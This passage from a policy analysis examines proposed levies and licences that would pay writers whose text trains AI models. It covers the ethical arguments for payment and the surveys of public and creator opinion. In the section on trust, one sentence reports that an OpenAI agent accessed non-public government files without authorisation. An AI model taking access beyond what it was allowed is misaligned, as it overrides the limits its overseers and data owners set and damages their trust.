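| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Age of the works | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future | Companies selling access to models in the EU; research and open-source releases exempt | Creators and rightsholders; a fixed share for libraries, open projects and public media | No limit | One EU fund, then many collecting societies |
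| Mistral | Commercial AI providers in Europe | Makers of new work and the cultural sector | New work only | One fund; no need to trace training text |
| India's working paper | AI developers, as a share of revenue | Registered rightsholders | Presumably the whole copyright term | Registration, then collecting bodies |
| European Parliament's resolution | Developers that buy voluntary collective licences | Members of the licensing bodies | Presumably the whole copyright term | Licensing bodies, with an EU office handling opt-outs |
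| Australian committee | Companies training language models in Australia | Rightsholders and creators | Undecided | Undecided |

None of these proposals includes an estimate of its running costs. Mistral's should be the cheapest, because a grant fund wouldn't have to work out whose text trained which model. But someone would have to choose who gets the grants, and a novelist who objects to training might get nothing while a film company gets a grant.

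Forum users do badly under all of these plans. Few belong to a collecting society or have registered a post. Under Open Future's plan, some money could reach them indirectly if their site counted as an open knowledge project, which seems plausible for Wikipedia but doubtful for Reddit.

The European Commission has not chosen between these ideas. In its consultation, it says it wants to "improve the conditions for creators' remuneration" and make it easier for AI companies to access content. Open Future argues that the two aims conflict as long as each licence is a separate transaction. Earlier in the year, the Parliament had asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences, according to Wolters Kluwer.

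Australia is at an earlier stage, and its government expects to have a draft law in early 2027. On 24 November 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to collect payment from companies that train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that don't comply. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, notes that the committee didn't say how payment would work and that it wants the country to attract AI investment. On 20 November the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

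If the Australian law follows the committee's wording, a company could avoid paying by training its models somewhere else. Open Future's version avoids this because the duty to pay depends on where the company sells access, regardless of where it trained the models.

A levy on sales has a different gap, since the activity it targets can move to products it doesn't cover. Samuelson's history of copyright disputes describes how Congress put a levy on digital audio recorders in 1992 to compensate the music industry for home copying. The computer industry had lobbied to exclude hard drives, people soon started keeping their music on computers, and the levy raised very little. An AI company could similarly give its chatbot away and earn money from advertising, or include it in the price of office software. Open Future lists how to count such uses among its open questions.

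The United States is the least likely of these places to adopt a levy. In its 2025 report on AI training, the Copyright Office declined to endorse compulsory collective licensing without evidence that the market had failed, according to Patently-O's *Copyright Thicket and President Trump's AI Training Data Solution* (2025). Samuelson also thinks Congress is too dysfunctional to pass a levy.

California has considered the more modest step of making developers list the registered works they train on. That would help owners make claims, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in Techdirt in June 2026 that the bill requires information that often doesn't exist. The Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works for developers to check against.

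### Payment by age

None of the five proposals sets a maximum age for the text that earns money, but Mistral's fund has the same effect as an age limit because it spends everything on new work. This makes it the closest to the economic recommendation, although Mensch presents it as support for culture and a way to give developers legal certainty. Under both the licences that developers have bought and the Anthropic settlement, old text earns money on the same terms as new text.

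An age limit would cost developers nothing under a revenue levy, since it changes only who shares the fund. If a forum's posts had accumulated evenly over 20 years, a five-year limit would quadruple the payment for each post that still qualified. It would also leave fewer people to trace and exclude those who are hardest to find. Publishers with large back catalogues would lose out, and they have the most to gain from a levy without a limit and the most influence over the rules.

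## Would paying contributors make AI more acceptable to the public?

A fund that pays only for new work, like the one Mensch proposed, fits the economics well but would strike many people as unfair. Developers built their models on existing text, and the people who wrote it would get nothing. Pollock judges copyright only by its effect on the public, but people who disagree with him have other reasons for wanting developers to pay, or at least to ask permission. Governments may also hope that the public will accept AI more readily if its makers treat contributors better.

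### Reasons to pay that don't depend on incentives

Suppose a woman wrote a gardening blog from 2008 to 2014, and several developers later trained on it. Paying her now can't increase what she wrote, so on the incentive argument the developers owe her nothing.

The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people come to own things by putting labour into them. Applied to training, the argument is that the blogger worked to write her posts, that developers profit from them, and that anyone who profits from another person's work should pay for it. But the last premise would also require payment from a garden centre that sold more roses because of her blog, and from a reader who learned pruning from it and now does it for a living, and hardly anyone thinks they should pay her. The speed and low cost of AI, which Pasquale and colleagues give as grounds for a learnright, explain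 why a developer could do writers more harm than a reader could, but not why her labour entitles her to a fee from the developer and not from the reader.

Even if Locke's labour argument works, it doesn't require long-lasting rights. A plumber charges once for mending a boiler, even if the repair lasts for years. In a 1694 memorandum, Locke suggested limiting booksellers' exclusive rights to perhaps fifty or seventy years after the author's death or the first printing, but those numbers don't follow from his theory of labour.

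Payment may not matter to someone who cares about consent. On this view, people should control how others use their work. The gardener agreed in 2008 to let people read her blog, but she could not have had chatbots in mind, so developers should have asked her. However, publishing always gives up some control. She could never have stopped readers from learning from her or repeating her advice, and developers say that training is also a form of learning. She might reply that developers, unlike her readers, copied every post to build a product.

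Many websites' terms already grant training rights, but that may not make training acceptable to the public. Loakman and Lin (2026) point out in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* that users often don't fully understand what they have agreed to. In Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), Australians discussing workplace surveillance doubted that people who agree to it to keep their jobs are choosing freely. A forum member who must accept the terms or leave is in a similar position, though with less at stake.

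A writer's refusal doesn't become consent after fifteen years, so a claim based on consent should last at least as long as the writer lives. Agreement, however, may expire. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), an interview study, found that almost all the creative workers wanted developers to ask them first and to tell them how long a company would keep their work. Many also worried about what AI might be able to do later, so a single early agreement could hurt them. Hutiri and colleagues add that agreeing to training means agreeing to every future use of the model, because opting out afterwards doesn't affect it. A consent rule might therefore require developers to ask again for each new model, or every few years.

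Another argument is that AI gets its value from the combined writing of millions of people, hardly any of whom were individually essential. If a few companies collect the gains, they are keeping something that many people produced together. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) make a version of this argument in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, where they describe AI firms as extractive institutions, a term economists use for arrangements that concentrate wealth and power in a few hands.

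One objection is that the public already gets most of the gains, if the estimates Peukert uses are right. Developers also supplied the chips and the research, and others could use the same text. A more awkward problem is that the argument for sharing the gains doesn't support collective licensing with royalties, the remedy Hazra and colleagues choose. They cite a definition of shared prosperity as rising incomes for the poorest 40% of people, but royalties would pay a newspaper group long before they reached a cleaner who has never posted anything. If the gains come from a common inheritance of language and knowledge, the cleaner has as good a claim as someone whose posts were used for training. That claim would last as long as the gains do, regardless of the age of any post.

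The last argument concerns the author's personal tie to a work. Many countries give authors moral rights, such as the right to be named and to object to distortions, because a poem or an essay expresses the person who made it. Misusing a work can therefore wrong its author even if she loses no money. Hutiri and colleagues say that creators may want to forbid uses that violate their personal values, and that many care most about their signature style and their likeness, which copyright mostly doesn't protect. The argument seems strong against a chatbot that writes columns in a living columnist's manner. It is weaker against training itself, which mixes a text with billions of others and doesn't show anyone a distorted copy. It also hardly applies to writing that expresses little of its author, such as a post about compost.

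Some works have no individual author to protect. Hutiri and colleagues note that communities may not regard a folk song they cherish as anyone's property. When a work does have an author, the author's moral rights may end with the copyright, as in Germany, or never expire, as in France.

| Reason for the claim | Who holds it | What would satisfy it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to write | People who will write new text | Enough money to change what they do | About 15 years for paid writing, one or less for unpaid |
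| Reward for work | The writer | A fee in proportion to the work | Possibly one payment |
| Consent | The writer | A request, and the power to refuse | The writer's life, with agreements that expire |
| Share of common gains | The public | Money or services for everyone | As long as the gains last |
| Personal tie | The author | Credit, and a veto over some uses | Life or longer |

### What the public thinks

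Opinion surveys can't show which of these reasons people have in mind. They mostly ask whether developers should need permission or should pay, and none of the surveys below asked how many years either requirement should last.

YouGov (2024) ran the largest survey, in the United States. It is more than two years old, but it seems to have had no sponsor with an obvious interest in the answer. YouGov also surveyed British adults for Cambridge University Press, which licenses its own books, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. RedBridge Group polled Australians for the Australian Recording Industry Association, which published the results in *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*. On the other side, Advanced Television's *British voters back AI-friendly copyright reform* (2026) reports a poll by Freshwater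 Strategy for a technology trade group. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so their sample does not represent the public of any country.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2024 | 12,841 US adults | Letting AI companies train on the open internet, "which includes large amounts of copyrighted data" | 20% for, 44% against, 36% neither |
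| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | 212 members of the public, mostly European | Training on public data without explicit consent | 4% for, 90% against |
| Talbot Mills, January 2026 | 2,010 Australian adults | Copyright issues in AI training | 72% concerned |
| Advanced Television, February 2026 | British voters | Letting AI models learn from publicly available online content | Support ahead by 14 points |
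| ARIA, October 2026 | 1,524 Australian adults | Keeping the permission rule, even if some companies then train elsewhere | 78% keep it, 9% change it |
| InPublishing, undated | 2,221 UK adults | Making companies pay creators for content they have used | 67% for, 9% against |

Most of these results favour contributors, but they depend heavily on wording. The British polls don't necessarily contradict each other, because a person can be happy for models to learn from public web pages and still want the companies to pay. Words like "learn" and "steal" also influence answers, since few people would object to learning or defend theft. American broadcasters found 77% support for a law against AI "stealing" journalism, according to NAB Show's *The Future of News*, but that figure reflects the word "stealing" more than opinion about training. The ARIA question presented permission as the existing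 rule, which encourages respondents to favour keeping it, though it also mentioned a cost. Asked more directly, 74% of the same sample said creators should have the right to decide, and 12% said they should not.

In the United States, Democrats and Republicans oppose unlicensed training at similar rates, 43% and 48% respectively, according to YouGov. Some people who know about AI also oppose it. Of the 76 academics and industry practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey, 64% opposed training without consent and 31% were in favour.

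Many people seem concerned about copyright in AI, but not strongly. Talbot Mills gave Australians a list of 17 worries about AI, and copyright tied for twelfth. Misinformation worried 84% of them and job losses 77%. Even in the group discussions of June 2026, only about half the participants, or somewhat more, had heard that developers train on creative work without permission or payment.

People also use AI while disapproving of how companies make it. In the British technology poll, 68% of voters said they used AI assistants, and nearly the same share of British adults want companies to pay creators. The public has largely accepted AI already if acceptance means using it, but people can use AI without trusting the companies or tolerating laws that favour them.

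### What writers and artists think

Creators have more at stake and firmer views, but they don't all want the same thing. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports the answers of 13,574 members of Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. Many would allow training on their work under certain conditions: 96% wanted fair compensation, 91% wanted to give permission and 87% wanted credit. About 81% would welcome a collective licence. The respondents had already joined a body that collects money for writers, so they presumably like collective payment more than most authors do.

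Visual artists gave very different answers when asked what compensation would be fair. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) includes replies from 252 of them.

| Answer | Share of artists |
|---|---|
| No compensation, but no for-profit use | 22% |
| Would donate their work freely | 20% |
| A share of revenue, in one of three forms | 25% |
| A flat fee | 9% |
| No profit needed, or no profit for anyone | 10% |
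| An AI tax | Under 1% |
| Something else, or none of the options | 13% |

About half of the artists chose an answer that would pay them nothing, and only about a third wanted a fee or a share of revenue. But 81% said developers should have to disclose in detail which images they train on. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), a survey of 459 artists, covers the same topics and may include some of the same people, so the two surveys shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

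Interviews with people who might use AI at work support the same conclusion. According to *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences* (2026), sound designers judged a tool's legitimacy by where its training data came from and whether the company was open about it. Novice artists in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) said their willingness to use AI features depended on whether contributors had given permission and been paid, and they wanted to see where the data came from. These findings are the best reasons to expect that fair treatment would win some people over. But the participants were predicting their own behavior, and they work in the fields that AI threatens most directly.

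### Protests and petitions

Campaigns attract people who feel strongly, so they can't show how many people agree. The British government proposed letting developers train on any work unless its owner opted out. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reports roughly 10,000 responses to the government's consultation through the official website. Of these, 88% wanted developers to get explicit permission and 3% backed the government's plan. The Portugal News (2026) gives a total of 11,500 responses and says the consultation followed a campaign by Elton John, Paul McCartney and other well-known artists.

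Those percentages describe only the people who chose to write in, and a sample of the whole country would certainly have included more who were unsure. The responses still had an effect. Lewis Silkin's *Opt out cop out* (2026) reports that ministers abandoned their preferred plan in March 2026 after the backlash.

Many people can support payment without feeling strongly about it. The Australian campaign Not AI's to Take wants companies to get permission and agree a payment, which is close to what 78% of ARIA's sample supported, but its petition had 13,530 signatures in November 2026, or about one for every 2,000 Australians. A government that wanted to reduce opposition could therefore gain more by satisfying a fairly small number of committed people than by changing the average poll answer. Some of those people can also withhold their work. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic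 Behavior and AI Training Data*, found that the affected Unsplash photographers changed the variety and novelty of their uploads as well as the number.

### Does asking matter more than paying?

Surveys rarely make people choose between payment and permission. British authors rated payment slightly above permission, but nearly all wanted both. The artists who would not allow commercial use at any price clearly put permission first.

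The Australian evidence suggests that the general public doesn't sharply separate payment from permission. In May 2026, Talbot Mills presented six focus groups with a hypothetical scheme modelled on radio, in which AI companies would pay a capped fee for distribution to artists. All six groups saw it as a fair compromise. Radio stations don't ask each performer before playing a record, so such a scheme would probably drop the permission requirement that 78% of ARIA's sample wanted to keep five months later. The focus groups had time to discuss the trade-off, whereas the poll asked a simple question about a rule that sounded fair. Six groups are too few to represent the country, but they show that at least some people will give up permission if creators are paid.

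ARIA objects that creators get paid only if companies need their permission, because a company that can use the work anyway has no reason to offer much. This is true of a record label with a famous catalogue, but a permission requirement helps a blogger very little, because developers can do without any one blog.

Asking every contributor is impractical, but AI developers can respect contributors' wishes in easier ways. They can publish what a model trained on, which artists supported more than any form of payment. They can also ask groups. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024) describes a shared dataset of choral recordings and a survey of the artists who contributed, meant to help design a way for them to govern the dataset together. A forum could let its members vote on a licensing deal before signing it. Members who lost the vote would still have a grievance, so it would make sense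 to let individuals opt out too.

### Would a small payment satisfy people or insult them?

Under Peukert's licence, most contributors might get $22 a year or less. One participant in the Australian groups asked, "would these creators get, like, one cent?" Talbot Mills says that people still wanted compensation despite such doubts, but needed more detail about how it could work.

Professionals are at greater risk of disappointment. Albanese (2026), in *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues*, reports a survey of nearly 2,000 respondents by an international federation of licensing bodies. More than half believed that AI licences would "greatly improve their economic situation". That could happen for authors whose publishers make deals like the HarperCollins one, but a levy of a few per cent seems unlikely to do the same for most writers.

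A small payment might please someone who mainly wants developers to admit that they owe something. It could annoy someone who objects to training, because it implies they were asking for money. A fifth of the artists said they would give their work freely, so a tiny fee could turn a gift into a badly paid sale, as with the retired plumber. Paying a forum, a library or a writers' fund would at least avoid sending people sums they might find insulting. Nobody seems to have tested how people react to any of these payments.

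### Does payment change how people feel about AI?

No published study seems to have measured whether paying contributors, or asking them first, makes the public trust or accept AI more. The closest is *Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023), which asked 200 people to imagine buying a T-shirt and choose between AI-generated designs priced from $9.99 to $19.99. People would pay more for designs in the style of a named artist, especially the Czech painter Alphonse Mucha. A second experiment varied how the artist was paid, and people were willing to pay a good deal more when the artist received a royalty.

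According to Emory Business' *AI Art* (2024), buyers also preferred a royalty for each use to a flat fee for including the artist's work in the training data. This suggests that payment for training might do less to win public approval, since it would usually be closer to the flat fee. The experiment used imagined purchases and famous artists whose influence was visible on the shirt. A chatbot's answer about compost has no visible link to the gardener whose writing helped train it, and a person who would pay extra for a shirt might not trust its maker more.

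Public confidence in AI companies also hasn't risen as developers have agreed to more payments. In August 2024, 59% of Americans had not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and the share was the same in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Between the two surveys, developers signed more licensing deals and Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement. This is weak evidence that payment doesn't increase public acceptance, because many people won't have heard of the settlement, those who have may have noticed the piracy more than the payment, and other news could have cancelled out any benefit.

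Much of the distrust also concerns issues that royalties don't address. In a CBS News poll (2026), 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and 78% thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power. In ARIA's poll, 68% of Australians trusted AI companies less after an OpenAI agent accessed non-public government files without authorisation. Talbot Mills showed 34 people eight measures and asked which would most increase their trust in AI. Privacy came first, but paying creators wasn't one of the eight, so its ranking is unknown.

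An inexpensive experiment could properly test whether payment makes AI more acceptable. Researchers could describe the same chatbot to several groups of people, changing only whether its maker had paid contributors, asked their permission, done both or done neither, and then measure how many people in each group trusted it or chose to use it. Until someone runs this test, the most reasonable guess is that payment would soften some professional creators' opposition and change the general public's attitude only slightly.

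### Royalties or a public dividend

If the complaint is that a few companies keep the gains from everyone's work, a tax that pays everyone addresses it more directly than royalties do. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,000 US adults, who could select any of seven policies. Taxing AI companies and data centres to pay all Americans a dividend came first, though at 39.9% it fell short of a majority. Free retraining followed at 37.3%, a difference well within the margin of error, and only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. Author royalties weren't on the list, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer a dividend to them.

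A dividend would be much easier to run, because nobody would have to work out who wrote what. It would also give most users back some of what they pay if AI companies raise prices to cover the payments. Talbot Mills found that Australians wanted the companies that profit to pay, not taxpayers or users directly. But according to a European Parliament (2025) briefing, end users, not AI firms, largely bear the cost of royalties, and a tax on AI revenue would probably raise prices in the same way. A tax on profits would fall more on the companies' owners but raise nothing from a company that makes a loss.

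The payments would still be small. If the $2.2 billion from Peukert's licence were divided among all 340 million Americans, each would get about $6.50 a year. Alaska's yearly dividend from its oil wealth, often between $1,000 and $2,000 per resident, is large enough for people to notice. For a 5% levy to pay every American $1,000 a year, AI companies would need annual revenue of $6.8 trillion.

A dividend would also pay a romance novelist who has lost half her sales the same as a neighbour who has lost nothing. Neither a dividend nor a royalty would help artists who want to keep their work out of commercial models. Those artists would need a working opt-out, which costs much less than either.
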